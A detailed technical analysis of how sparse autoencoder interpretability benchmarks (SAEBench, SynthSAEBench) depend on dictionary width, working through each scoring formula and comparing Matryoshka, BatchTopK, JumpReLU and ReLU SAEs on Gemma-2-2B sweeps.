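Experiments on synthetic data can settle causal questions that experiments on language models cannot. Chanin and colleagues could make one feature depend on another without changing anything else, which nobody can do inside Gemma. Synthetic data also rules out a common explanation for poor results, that the model's concepts may not be simple directions. The features in *SynthSAEBench* are simple directions by construction, and the best SAE still has an F1 of about 0.88. Classifiers trained with labels on the same activations reach 0.97, so the activations contain the information and the SAEs fail to isolate it.

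Feature recovery also needs a direct test because ordinary scores can mislead. Shi and colleagues cite a finding that SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones on several evaluations. Only a comparison with known features can show clearly that such an SAE has learned little, though how well benchmark scores reflect ground truth in general is a separate question.

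Synthetic data cannot show how large these effects are in a language model, because researchers choose the properties that determine their size. Absorption depends on how many child features each feature has and how often those children fire. Hedging depends on the correlations between features and on how many features lack latents. A ranking at 4,096 latents on 16,384 synthetic features therefore doesn't correspond to a ranking at any particular width on Gemma-2-2B.

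An SAE trained on a real language model could have far fewer latents per feature than one trained on the benchmark. By the benchmark paper's estimate, the synthetic features overlap about as much as one billion features would in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. If Gemma had a billion features, a 65k SAE would have one latent for every 15,000 of them, while the recommended synthetic SAE has one for every four.

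## How the scoring formulas respond to more latents

Extra latents can change a benchmark score in two ways. The dependence on width is learned if the change comes from the SAE learning different latents, as the theory predicts. It is mechanical if the formula gives a different score for the same latents in a larger dictionary.

None of SAEBench's scores depends on the number of latents alone. If we added 61,440 latents that never fire to an SAE with 4,096, its width would become 65,536, but it would work exactly as before. Its scores should not change, because a dead latent never ranks among the most relevant ones, adds nothing to a reconstruction, and is skipped by the interpretability test.

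The formulas contain fixed numbers, such as one probed latent or 20 ablated ones, that determine how strongly a change in the latents affects the score. Greater width also lowers the average firing rate, which is L0 divided by the number of latents. Individual latents need not fire less often, though, because the extra latents could all be rare ones added to an unchanged set.

### k-sparse probing

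Karvonen and colleagues compute the k-sparse probing score on 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets, which cover professions, product reviews, languages, programming languages and news topics. Each task has four steps:

1. Run 4,000 labelled texts, cut to 128 tokens, through the language model and the SAE, and average each latent's value over the tokens of each text.
2. For every latent in the dictionary, subtract its average on texts without the concept from its average on texts with it.
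3. Keep the k latents with the largest differences, for k of 1, 2 and 5.
4. Train a logistic regression (a simple linear classifier) on those k values and measure its accuracy on 1,000 new texts.

The main results use k = 1. Suppose an SAE has split a concept evenly over $m$ latents, each of which fires on its own share of the positive texts and never on a negative one. If half the test texts are positive, a classifier with $k$ of these latents catches $k/m$ of the positives and rejects every negative, so

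$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{k}{2m} \quad \text{for } k \le m$$

With four latents, accuracy is 62.5% at k = 1, 75% at k = 2 and 100% at k = 4.

| Latents sharing the concept | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 62.5% | 75% | 100% |
| 16 | 53.1% | 56.3% | 65.6% |

A classifier that could use every relevant latent would get 100% in all three rows. If the wider of two SAEs has split the concept more finely, it scores lower at k = 1 even though it has lost no information.

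Width can also raise the score when the concept is finer than any latent in the narrow SAE. Say the task is to recognise French, half the negative texts are in Spanish or Italian, and the narrow SAE has only a latent for Romance languages. This latent fires on every positive text and half the negatives, for an accuracy of 75%. A wider SAE with a latent for French gets 100%. If a still wider one splits French into four topics, accuracy at k = 1 falls to 62.5%. Each concept therefore has its own best width, and the benchmark averages over 35 tasks, so a wider SAE may raise accuracy on some of them and lower it on others.

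Splitting lowers scores on the real test less than the balanced example suggests. Positive texts can make up as little as 20% of a task, in which case a classifier that always answers "no" already gets 80%, and the four-way split gets 85% at k = 1. Averaging over tokens also reduces the effect of splitting. If a text contains ten relevant tokens and each one activates one of the four latents at random, the chosen latent fires somewhere in 94% of the positive texts. Splitting lowers the score most when the latents fire on different texts, for example by topic, and less when they fire on different words within the same text.

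Part of the score seems to be mechanical. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, gave a 16k SAE random weights and adjusted its firing threshold to keep L0 the same. On a reduced set of tasks at k = 5, it scored 0.744, while the trained SAE scored 0.858. Some of the 0.744 is the accuracy of guessing the more common answer, but picking the best five of 16,384 arbitrary latents probably adds to it. A larger random dictionary has more latents to pick from, so the random SAE's score should rise with width, though Chanin tested only one width.

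He also shuffled the decoder directions of the trained SAE, so that every latent fired as before but wrote the wrong direction. The probing score only fell from 0.858 to 0.857, so absorption affects it only by changing when latents fire. For example, if a "starts with S" latent misses a fifth of the words that start with S, accuracy on a balanced test at k = 1 is 90%, whatever direction the absorbing latents write.

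### The splitting count

Chanin and colleagues count splits with the same kind of probe, applied to the first letters of words. They add latents one at a time and count a split whenever going from $k$ to $k+1$ latents raises F1 by more than 0.03. In one 16k SAE from Gemma Scope, for example, the letter L has one latent for lowercase and another for uppercase, and the probe improves markedly when it can use both. Chanin and colleagues chose 0.03 after seeing that clear cases like this raised F1 by 0.05 to 0.1.

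Unlike the main probing score, they pick latents by training a classifier on all the latents with an L1 penalty on its weights, then keeping the latents with the largest weights.

The threshold responds to width in an odd way. With $m$ equal, perfectly precise pieces, a probe on $k$ of them has a recall of $k/m$, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2k}{m + k}$$

When a concept is split into four pieces, probes with one, two, three and four latents have F1 scores of 0.40, 0.67, 0.86 and 1.00, and the count is correctly four. When a concept is split into 64 pieces, adding the second latent raises F1 from 0.0308 to 0.0606. This gain of 0.0298 is just below the threshold, so the concept is counted as unsplit.

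A latent for a single word almost never counts as a split. If the main latents already detect 80% of a letter's words with perfect precision, another latent must add about five percentage points of recall to raise F1 by 0.03, or about 140 words for a letter with 2,800 test words. This is partly deliberate, since the rule is meant to count a few large pieces and leave single-word latents to the absorption score. A wider dictionary can therefore raise or lower the count, depending on how finely it divides the concept.

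### Two absorption scores

Both absorption scores begin with an ordinary linear probe for each first letter, trained on the language model's activations. The probe supplies a reference direction for the letter, and the splitting rule selects the letter's main latents.

The original score is a rate. Chanin and colleagues look at words that the probe classifies correctly but on which no main latent fires. For each word they estimate how much switching off each active latent would weaken the model's preference for the correct letter over the other 25. A word counts as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect meets two conditions. Its cosine similarity with the probe must exceed 0.025, and its effect must be at least 1.0 larger than the next latent's. Then

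$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{absorbed words}}{\text{words the probe classifies correctly}}$$

Chanin and colleagues think this rate is an underestimate. The measurement also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has moved the letter information to a later token, so switching off latents at the word itself has little effect.

Karvonen and colleagues replaced the switching-off step with a calculation that works at every layer. Each active latent $i$ has a value $a_i$ and a unit decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_i$, so it contributes $a_i (\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{p})$ along the probe direction $\mathbf{p}$. The score for one word is

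$$\frac{C_{\text{other}}}{C_{\text{other}} + C_{\text{main}}}$$

where $C_{\text{main}}$ is the sum of the main latents' contributions and $C_{\text{other}}$ is the sum over all other latents with a positive contribution. The score is zero if the main latents already account for the activation's whole projection onto the probe. SAEBench averages it over the words that the probe classifies correctly.

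For example, Chanin and colleagues found that the latent for *short* in one Gemma Scope SAE has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe. That is about a fifth of the main latent's cosine similarity, which is therefore roughly 0.6. The latent values below are invented, and the activation's projection onto the probe is 7 in each case.

| Case | Main latent contributes | Other latents contribute | SAEBench score | Original rate counts it? |
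|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full absorption | 0 | 50 × 0.12 = 6 | 6 / 6 = 1 | Yes, if the effect is 1.0 above the next |
| Partial absorption | 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 | 40 × 0.12 = 4.8 | 4.8 / 6 = 0.8 | No, the main latent fires |
| Two equal absorbers | 0 | 3 + 3 = 6 | 6 / 6 = 1 | No, neither has a clear lead |

L0 limits the number of nonzero terms in the sum over absorbing latents, even though the SAEBench paper sets the maximum number of absorbing latents to the dictionary size. That maximum allows 65,536 terms for a 65k SAE and 4,096 for a 4k one, but a latent that doesn't fire has $a_i = 0$ and contributes nothing. At an L0 of 40, the sum has about 40 nonzero terms at either width.

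L0 could matter a lot here. The other thresholds in the paper are so loose that any active latent with a positive contribution counts as absorbing. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, two unrelated directions typically have a cosine of about ±0.02. Twenty unrelated latents with a cosine of +0.02 and a value of 10 each would contribute 4. On an ordinary word where the main latent contributes 6, the score would be 0.4 even with no absorption. More active latents could add more of this background contribution. However, Karvonen and colleagues measured less absorption at higher L0, so background is unlikely to dominate their results.

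The settings appear to have changed little since the paper. PyPI's *SAE Bench* package page describes the defaults in version 0.6.0 as the paper's own values. An April 2025 results file on Hugging Face, for a Matryoshka SAE with 32,768 latents, records an F1 threshold of 0.03 and a limit of ten main latents, but has no entry for the maximum number of absorbing latents. Background also appears to be small in practice, since the letter J has an average absorption score of 0.0001 over 413 words in the same file.

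Width has more influence through the choice of main latents. Suppose a letter splits into equal pieces that never fire together, and each piece writes the letter's direction in full. Applying the 0.03 threshold and the limit of ten gives:

| Equal pieces | Main latents | Absorption score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 8 | 0.84 |
| 64 | 1 | 0.98 |

The SAE does the same thing in every row, only more finely, but the result changes from pure splitting to almost total absorption. Real pieces are uneven in size, so the change should be more gradual. In the Hugging Face file, the letter S has eight main latents and an absorption score of 0.20, while the letter C has one main latent and a score of 0.77. The rule may have missed medium-sized pieces of C, or many small latents may really absorb it, and the summary numbers aren't enough to tell which.

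The two absorption methods can also disagree on other concepts. *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?*, a blog post by kubadvorak, tests both on whether a word is capitalised. A projection method that looks for a single dominant latent found absorption in 12% of cases, compared with 3% for a random direction. The switching-off method found none in 727 words on Gemma-2-2B. This is one small effect on one property, and the projection method differs slightly from SAEBench's score, but the disagreement is a reason not to compare absorption numbers from different formulas.

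### Switching off a fixed number of latents

SCR starts from a classifier with a deliberate bias. Karvonen and colleagues train it to distinguish, say, professors from nurses on texts where every professor is male and every nurse female, so it learns to use gender as well as profession. They then rank the latents by how much each affects a separate gender probe, set the top $N$ to zero, and test the classifier on texts where gender and profession are independent. The score is

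$$S_{\text{SCR}} = \frac{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{direct}} - A_{\text{biased}}}$$

where $A_{\text{biased}}$ is the biased classifier's accuracy, $A_{\text{after}}$ its accuracy after the ablation, and $A_{\text{direct}}$ the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on profession. If these are 0.60, 0.74 and 0.95, the ablation has closed 0.14 of a gap of 0.35, for a score of 0.4.

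TPP applies a similar test to several classes. It trains a probe for each class $j$, then switches off the $N$ latents most relevant to class $i$. With $A_j$ as probe $j$'s normal accuracy and $A_{i,j}$ as its accuracy after that ablation, the score is

$$S_{\text{TPP}} = \underset{i=j}{\text{mean}}\,(A_j - A_{i,j}) - \underset{i \neq j}{\text{mean}}\,(A_j - A_{i,j})$$

which is the damage to the intended class minus the average damage to the others. The formula in the SAEBench paper subtracts in the opposite order, which would give good SAEs negative scores, so this is presumably a slip in the notation.

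The main SAEBench results use $N = 20$, while Chanin treats 10 as the standard setting. Twenty latents are 0.49% of a 4k dictionary and 0.03% of a 65k one. The effect of switching them off depends on how many latents carry the concept, so the smaller percentage does not by itself handicap wide SAEs, as the dead-latent example shows. If gender is spread evenly over 10 latents, switching off 20 can remove all of it. If a wider SAE spreads it over 40, switching off 20 removes half.

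A wider dictionary can also raise the scores. A narrow SAE may use one latent for both attorneys and accountants, so ablating it reduces both probes' accuracy and lowers TPP, while a wider SAE may separate them. Both scores are also computed with the SAE's reconstruction error added back after the ablation. Any gender information that a narrow SAE failed to reconstruct stays in that error, so ablating latents cannot remove it.

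Karvonen and colleagues tested whether the fixed budget explains why SCR falls with width for most architectures. They repeated the comparison with budgets from 5 to 500 latents, and SCR still fell for the non-hierarchical designs. But each comparison used the same budget at both widths. If the budget explanation is correct, SCR should fall at 5 or 20 latents, so only the large budgets test it, and large ablations start to remove information the classifier needs.

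Chanin's average scores for two Gemma Scope SAEs show how much the choice matters:

| What is equal | 16k SAE | 65k SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Number of latents: 20 each | 0.363 | 0.263 |
| Share of the dictionary: 5 and 20 | 0.215 | 0.263 |
| Neither: the best budget for each (50 and 100) | 0.410 | 0.364 |

The narrower SAE scores 0.10 higher when the number of latents is equal and 0.05 lower when the share of latents is equal. Using an equal share probably overcorrects, because there is little reason to expect a dictionary four times as wide to have four times as many gender latents. The best-budget comparison seems the fairest of the three, and the narrower SAE still scores higher on it, by about half as much as in the standard comparison. The two SAEs may also differ in L0, so width may not fully explain the gap.

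### Automated interpretability

SAEBench scores interpretability on a random sample of 1,000 latents that are not dead. A language model (GPT-4o mini) reads texts on which a latent fires and writes a description of it. It then uses the description to predict which of 14 new sequences activate the latent. Two of these contain the latent's strongest activations, two come from a sample weighted towards strong activations, and ten are random. The score is the share of correct predictions.

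A sample of a thousand latents covers about 24% of a 4k dictionary but only 1.5% of a 65k one. This difference has only a modest effect on the precision of an average, which depends mainly on sample size. Sampling a quarter of the dictionary makes the standard error about 13% smaller than sampling a tiny part of it, and doesn't bias the average.

But widening an SAE changes the population of latents being sampled. Every sampled latent counts equally, however often it fires. If a wider SAE keeps all the old latents and adds thousands of narrow ones that are easy to describe, its score rises even though the old latents are no clearer. The score also excludes dead latents, so an SAE with many of them is scored only on its live ones.

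A higher firing rate should also put more weak activations in random sequences, and these are hard to predict from a description based mostly on strong ones. If firings were independent, an average latent in a 4k SAE with an L0 of 40 would fire in 71% of random 128-token sequences, compared with 7.5% for a 65k SAE with the same L0. Real firings cluster, so both figures are too high, but latents in the narrow SAE should still fire in more sequences.

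The useful range of the interpretability score also begins near 0.7. If none of the ten random sequences activates the latent, always answering "no" is correct for 10 of the 14 sequences, or 71%. In a smaller run with 200 latents, Chanin's random SAE scored 0.694 and the trained one 0.790. Shuffling the decoder left the score at 0.790, so the interpretability score, like probing, depends only on when latents fire.

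### Controls for each score

RAVEL trains a mask over all the latents, so it sets no fixed limit on the number of latents used, but the mask for a 65k SAE has 16 times as many entries as the mask for a 4k SAE and is fitted with the same 7,000 examples. Unlearning discards latents that fire too often on ordinary text, with cut-offs of 0.1% and 1%, and then suppresses 10 or 20 of the rest. At an L0 of 40, a latent with the average firing rate fails the 0.1% cut-off in a 4k SAE but passes it in a 65k one. Loss recovered has no fixed number of latents or firing-rate cut-off, so width affects it only through the quality of the reconstruction.

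The controls below would remove or reduce the part of each width effect that comes from the scoring formula. They would not correct for differences in what SAEs learn at different widths, so architecture comparisons still need matched widths.

| Score | How width affects it | Control |
|---|---|---|
| k-sparse probing | A fixed k penalises splitting and rewards finer latents; more candidates may raise the floor | Raise k until accuracy levels off; compare with a random SAE of the same width and L0 |
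| Splitting count | The 0.03 threshold and the limit of ten miss fine splits | Count the latents needed to reach a fixed share of the full probe's F1 |
| Absorption, original rate | Mostly learned; misses partial and shared absorption | Add up the effects of all absorbing latents, including when a main latent fires weakly |
| Absorption, SAEBench score | Mostly learned; the splitting rule decides which latents are main | Choose main latents by a fixed recall target; match L0 |
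| SCR and TPP | A fixed N removes less of a concept that more latents share | Choose N for each SAE so that the targeted probe loses the same accuracy |
| Automated interpretability | The mix of latents and their firing rates change | Compare latents with similar firing rates |
| RAVEL | The mask has more entries to fit | Limit every mask to the same number of candidate latents |
| Unlearning | A fixed number of latents and fixed firing-rate cut-offs | Choose both for each SAE at equal damage to other knowledge |
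| Loss recovered | Learned only | None needed beyond matched width and L0 |

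## Controlled sweeps: the same training at 4k, 16k and 65k latents

The scoring formulas can exaggerate or hide an effect of width. To measure how large the effect is in practice, researchers have to train the same architectures at several widths and keep everything else equal. The largest attempt is the SAEBench sweep, in which Karvonen and colleagues trained 252 SAEs, one for each combination of architecture, width, L0 target and language model. They trained each SAE on 500 million tokens from The Pile, a public text collection, with the same learning rate and batch size.

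The SAEBench paper presents its width results as charts. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) report a smaller sweep, with exact scores in tables, in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*. They studied how much training data an SAE needs and hardly discuss width, but they trained ReLU, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs at both 16k and 65k latents, on the same layer of Gemma-2-2B and mostly with SAEBench's settings. The main difference is the training text, which came from FineWeb, a collection of web pages.

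This table has their scores after 500 million tokens. In each cell, the score at 16k comes before the arrow and the score at 65k after it. Higher is better throughout.

| Score | L0 | BatchTopK | JumpReLU | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | 80 | 0.987 → 0.990 | 0.987 → 0.990 | 0.985 → 0.987 |
| | 160 | 0.992 → 0.992 | 0.992 → 0.992 | 0.990 → 0.992 |
| Automated interpretability | 80 | 0.821 → 0.831 | 0.822 → 0.813 | 0.849 → 0.820 |
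| | 160 | 0.800 → 0.792 | 0.775 → 0.755 | 0.827 → 0.817 |
| 1 minus absorption | 80 | 0.907 → 0.750 | 0.865 → 0.729 | 0.993 → 0.980 |
| | 160 | 0.975 → 0.923 | 0.952 → 0.872 | 0.978 → 0.986 |
| SCR | 80 | 0.354 → 0.261 | 0.325 → 0.255 | 0.459 → 0.433 |
| | 160 | 0.328 → 0.202 | 0.325 → 0.231 | 0.442 → 0.352 |
| TPP | 80 | 0.039 → 0.019 | 0.045 → 0.022 | 0.130 → 0.091 |
| | 160 | 0.087 → 0.060 | 0.108 → 0.053 | 0.204 → 0.151 |
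| Sparse probing (k = 1) | 80 | 0.765 → 0.731 | 0.748 → 0.718 | 0.806 → 0.782 |
| | 160 | 0.704 → 0.721 | 0.729 → 0.709 | 0.785 → 0.753 |
| RAVEL | 80 | 0.573 → 0.584 | 0.572 → 0.582 | 0.560 → 0.607 |
| | 160 | 0.619 → 0.619 | 0.604 → 0.630 | 0.610 → 0.624 |
| Unlearning | 80 | 0.065 → 0.168 | 0.090 → 0.133 | 0.034 → 0.062 |
| | 160 | 0.058 → 0.084 | 0.019 → 0.308 | 0.011 → 0.051 |

The table leaves out ReLU because its L0 changed with width. The penalty that gave an L0 of 84 at 16k gave 107 at 65k, and with another penalty the L0 rose from 163 to 220.

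### What width does to each score

Karvonen and colleagues found that loss recovered generally rises with width for every architecture, and in the table it rises or stays level. The gains are at most 0.003 because these SAEs already recover about 99% of the loss.

SAEBench also reports that automated interpretability generally rises with width for all architectures. In the newer sweep, however, the score falls from 16k to 65k latents in five of six cases. Both results could be right if most of the gain comes between 4k and 16k, which only SAEBench covers.

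Width has its clearest effect on absorption in both sweeps. Karvonen and colleagues found that absorption worsens with width for every architecture, though only slightly for Matryoshka. In Ghosh and colleagues' results at an L0 of 80, increasing the width from 16k to 65k latents raises absorption from 0.09 to 0.25 for BatchTopK and from 0.14 to 0.27 for JumpReLU, but only from 0.01 to 0.02 for Matryoshka. For ReLU at its strongest penalty, absorption rises from 0.27 to 0.52. The effect of width alone is probably larger, because ReLU's L0 also rose, and a higher L0 normally lowers absorption.

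The SCR results are less consistent. In their main text, Karvonen and colleagues call Matryoshka the only architecture that improves on feature disentanglement as width grows. But the caption of one of their charts, which compares SCR at 16k and 65k for several ablation budgets, lists ReLU as improving too. This contradicts the main text, though it doesn't make ReLU a good choice, because ReLU starts from the lowest SCR of any design.

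Ghosh and colleagues' tables support neither improvement. All six of their 16k ReLU SAEs have an SCR of at least 0.207, while none of the six at 65k exceeds 0.184, so mismatched L0 can't easily explain the drop. Matryoshka's SCR also falls, by 6% at an L0 of 80 and 20% at 160, compared with 26% and 38% for BatchTopK. Matryoshka clearly holds up better in a wide dictionary, but only one of the two sweeps supports the claim that its SCR improves with width.

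The scores grouped under "feature disentanglement" also respond to width in different ways. TPP falls in every row of the table, by about half for BatchTopK at the lower L0. RAVEL rises or stays level, and unlearning rises in every row. Unlearning's fixed firing-rate cut-offs would produce a rise, but the jump from 0.019 to 0.308 for JumpReLU looks too erratic to explain that way.

Karvonen and colleagues describe sparse probing scores as falling within a narrow range across architectures, widths and sparsities, although every SAE beats the 0.65 that a probe gets from a single entry of the activation vector. The best 1-latent probing scores in their sweep belong to 65k ReLU SAEs with an L0 above 200. The same result appears in the newer sweep, where a 65k ReLU SAE with an L0 of 378 scores 0.819, the highest of any Gemma-2-2B SAE with the full training. ReLU SAEs, which do worst on absorption,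 therefore do best on probing when they can use several hundred latents per token.

Karvonen and colleagues suspect that feature splitting causes the declines. In their account, plain designs break concepts into pieces as they widen, while Matryoshka's inner levels keep the general version of each concept. This fits the theory, but they didn't test it, for example by counting the pieces of the concepts used in SCR.

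### The Matryoshka result at 65k

Most of the case for Matryoshka SAEs comes from the widest dictionaries. At 65k on Gemma-2-2B, Karvonen and colleagues rank Matryoshka highest on absorption, SCR, TPP, RAVEL and sparse probing in the usual range of L0, though it often loses that lead above an L0 of 200. At an L0 below 100, it ranks fifth of seven on loss recovered, behind BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU and Gated.

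Bussmann and colleagues give these figures for a width of 65k and an L0 of 40:

| | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption (lower is better) | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

Absorption falls roughly tenfold, while reconstruction worsens by two percentage points. This loss matters less than it seems, because at higher L0 the language model predicts text about equally well from either SAE's output.

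An example from a small model trained on children's stories shows what the absorption figures mean. Bussmann and colleagues found a latent for female words in a plain SAE with 300 latents. It fired on "she", "girl" and names such as Lily and Sue. In a plain SAE with 1,000 latents, the matching latent no longer fired on "Lily", because a separate latent fired on that name instead. Their Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had separate latents for Lily and Sue, but its latent for female names still fired on both. They picked this example by hand, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

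The Matryoshka SAE paper has a scaling chart that averages each score over L0 values of 40, 80 and 160 at widths of 4k, 16k and 65k. As width increases, Matryoshka improves or stays stable on almost all scores, while the alternatives often decline. The chart isn't independent confirmation of SAEBench, because the baselines are SAEBench's own SAEs and Adam Karvonen is an author of both papers.

The headline absorption figures come from a favourable part of the grid, with the widest dictionary and the second-lowest L0 target. The absorption gap in the table above is 0.44. In Ghosh and colleagues' SAEs of the same width, it is 0.23 at an L0 of 80 and 0.06 at 160. The training text differs and the scoring code may have changed, so the three gaps don't form a precise curve. Still, anyone quoting "0.05 against 0.49" should also quote the width and the L0.

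### Whether the ranking changes with width

Karvonen and colleagues have made two statements about narrower dictionaries that seem to conflict. Their paper reports similar trends at smaller widths, with clearer differences at larger ones, but on the project's web page they warn that Matryoshka's improvements "may be diminished or non-existent at smaller scales". The first statement suggests that the ranking holds at smaller widths, while the second leaves open that there may be no meaningful ranking at 4k or 16k.

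The paper charts every score at 4k, 16k and 65k but doesn't tabulate them, so the best way to put numbers on the disagreement is to subtract BatchTopK's scores from Matryoshka's in the newer sweep:

| Matryoshka's lead over BatchTopK | 16k, L0 80 | 65k, L0 80 | 16k, L0 160 | 65k, L0 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minus absorption | 0.086 | 0.230 | 0.003 | 0.063 |
| SCR | 0.105 | 0.172 | 0.114 | 0.150 |
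| TPP | 0.091 | 0.072 | 0.117 | 0.091 |
| Sparse probing | 0.041 | 0.051 | 0.081 | 0.032 |
| RAVEL | −0.013 | 0.023 | −0.009 | 0.005 |

Each statement is right about some of the scores. At the lower L0, the absorption lead nearly triples between 16k and 65k. At the higher L0, it is practically zero at 16k, so "non-existent" is accurate there. On SCR, Matryoshka has a substantial lead at 16k, and the lead is between a third and two thirds larger at 65k. Both designs score lower at 65k, and the lead grows only because BatchTopK's score falls more.

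The TPP lead over BatchTopK shrinks with width when measured as a difference but grows when measured as a ratio, because both scores fall and BatchTopK's falls proportionally faster. At an L0 of 80, the ratio rises from 3.3 to 4.8 times BatchTopK's score. The better measure depends on whether a given difference in TPP means the same thing at 0.02 as at 0.13, which nobody has established.

RAVEL is the only score on which the order reverses at both values of L0, with BatchTopK ahead at 16k and Matryoshka ahead at 65k. This is weak evidence that width changes the ranking, because the RAVEL score of the 16k BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 80 varies between 0.540 and 0.578 as the amount of training data changes, with no consistent direction. That range is wider than any of the RAVEL gaps in the table.

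Comparisons between similar designs are much less stable. Across eight scores at two values of L0, the order of BatchTopK and JumpReLU reverses between 16k and 65k in seven of 16 comparisons. Most of these gaps are small. At an L0 of 160, for example, BatchTopK leads on SCR by 0.003 at 16k and trails by 0.029 at 65k. A narrow win over JumpReLU at one width therefore gives little reason to expect a win at another. Matryoshka's order relative to one of these two designs reverses in five of 32 comparisons, four of them on RAVEL, but its leads on absorption, SCR, TPP and probing never reverse in these data.

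Sparsity affects the absorption lead about as much as width does. At 65k latents and an L0 of 80, the lead is 0.230. Cutting the width to a quarter lowers it by 0.144, and doubling L0 lowers it by 0.167. Two studies that both used 65k dictionaries but different L0 values could therefore report absorption leads that differ nearly as much as those from two studies at different widths.

The comparison at 4k is less certain because the newer sweep has no SAEs that narrow. SAEBench's trends indicate that Matryoshka's SCR rises from 4k to 65k while BatchTopK's falls. If so, Matryoshka's lead must be smaller at 4k. The theory also predicts a smaller absorption lead at that width. In their preliminary experiments, Bussmann and colleagues found larger differences between designs at 65k than at 16k, so they ran most of those experiments only at 65k. This was a sensible way to save compute, but it meant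 choosing their design at the width where its advantage is largest.

Matryoshka training also isn't quite the same method at each width. The usual recipe sets the inner levels as fractions of the whole dictionary. The smallest is 1/32, which is 2,048 latents in a 65k SAE and 512 in a 16k one, and would be only 128 in a 4k one. Chanin and colleagues measured the most hedging in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, so the inner levels of a narrow Matryoshka SAE should show a lot of hedging. If Matryoshka's lead does vanish at 4k, the small inner levels may be part of the reason. This could be tested with a sweep that keeps the smallest level at 2,048 latents.

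### A narrow SAE inside a wide one

Width could explain Matryoshka's results at 65k, because narrow SAEs absorb less than wide ones and a Matryoshka SAE contains a narrow SAE. The tests for absorption, probing, SCR and TPP all select the most relevant latents from the whole dictionary, and for a general concept those will often come from the innermost level. A comparison of two 65k SAEs might then effectively compare the 2k latents in that level with the other SAE's 65k, and width alone would predict the result.

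Data from an actual Matryoshka SAE make this more plausible. Bussmann and colleagues trained one with nested levels of 2,304, 4,608, 9,216, 18,432 and 36,864 latents. On an average token, 32 latents fired, and 22 of them came from the first 2,304, so 6% of the dictionary accounted for 69% of the firing. An average latent in the innermost level fired more than 30 times as often as an average latent outside it.

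To compare the levels with ordinary narrow SAEs, they trained five BatchTopK SAEs at the same five widths and matched each one's L0 to the corresponding level. This is the right design for testing the objection, but they measured only reconstruction and shared structure between latents. The BatchTopK SAEs explained more variance, which is unsurprising because each had all its latents trained for a single purpose. The difference in the language model's prediction loss shrank as more levels were used.

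They measured shared structure with meta-SAEs, as Leask and colleagues had done. The more variance a meta-SAE explains, the more the latents have in common. At full width, it explained 55% of the variance for BatchTopK and 42% for Matryoshka. The BatchTopK figure rose with width, while the Matryoshka figure stayed roughly constant, so the latents of the full Matryoshka SAE share about as much structure as those of its narrow core. This result fits the objection, but it also fits the claim that Matryoshka training prevents the problems of a wide dictionary. Absorption and SCR scores for the same ten dictionaries would have been more informative.

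The tables from Ghosh and colleagues allow a partial substitute, comparing a 65k Matryoshka SAE with a 16k BatchTopK SAE. The two happen to have the same loss recovered, 0.987 at an L0 of 80 and 0.992 at 160, so the comparison holds sparsity and reconstruction equal instead of width.

| Lead of a 65k Matryoshka SAE | Over 65k BatchTopK | Over 16k BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minus absorption, L0 80 | 0.230 | 0.073 |
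| 1 minus absorption, L0 160 | 0.063 | 0.011 |
| SCR, L0 80 | 0.172 | 0.079 |
| SCR, L0 160 | 0.150 | 0.024 |

Using the narrower BatchTopK SAE removes between half and five sixths of Matryoshka's lead. Matryoshka is still ahead in every row, but 16k latents is far more than the 2,048 in its innermost level. A 2k or 4k BatchTopK SAE might close the rest of the gap or even overtake Matryoshka, though with worse reconstruction.

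Bussmann and colleagues' other experiments bear on the same question from a different side. They changed the inner levels of 65k SAEs trained on 200 million tokens:

| Change | What improved | What got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Three levels, the smallest with 8,192 latents | Loss recovered | Absorption, SCR |
| Ten levels, the smallest with 384 latents | Absorption, slightly | Loss recovered, interpretability |
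| More weight on the levels that add the most latents | Prediction loss | Absorption, SCR |
| Outer levels cannot adjust inner latents | Absorption at low L0 | Loss recovered, sparse probing, SCR |

The two changes in the number of levels give some support to the objection, at least for absorption. Absorption was lower with a narrower core and higher with a wider one, although the number of levels changed at the same time.

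The last row is evidence that a narrow core isn't the whole explanation. In a standard Matryoshka SAE, the errors of the outer levels also influence how the inner latents learn. When Bussmann and colleagues blocked that influence, the innermost level became very close to an ordinary narrow SAE with a wider one built around it. If a narrow core were enough, this version should have done at least as well as the standard one. It did on absorption at low L0, but it did worse on probing and SCR, so joint training seems to contribute something that a narrow SAE doesn't have.

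Hedging would explain the pattern, since a core trained in isolation should hedge like any other narrow SAE. The LessWrong post *a bunch of matryoshka saes* releases more SAEs of this kind. Their developers keep the influence of the outer levels because absorption then offsets some of the hedging.

The current evidence suggests that a narrow core accounts for much of the absorption result and less of the SCR result. The Matryoshka SAE still supplies both general and specific latents in one dictionary, whereas a 2k BatchTopK SAE loses the specific ones, so this isn't necessarily a flaw in the design. But the Matryoshka SAE's wins at 65k don't show that its general latents are better than those of a well-chosen narrow SAE, which is the comparison that matters to someone who only needs general concepts.

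### How training length changes the width effect

Karvonen and colleagues point out that they trained the SAEs in these sweeps on the same number of tokens, but that computation grows in proportion to width. A 65k SAE therefore received about 16 times as much computation as a 4k one. Matryoshka training with five levels also takes about 50% longer than ordinary training.

The wide SAEs, however, had less training per latent. At an L0 of 80, the average latent in a 4k SAE fires about 9.8 million times over 500 million tokens, compared with 610,000 times in a 65k SAE. Karvonen and colleagues tested intermediate checkpoints of their 16k TopK and ReLU SAEs and found that most scores were close to their final values by 50 million tokens. They add that longer training may be worthwhile for larger dictionaries.

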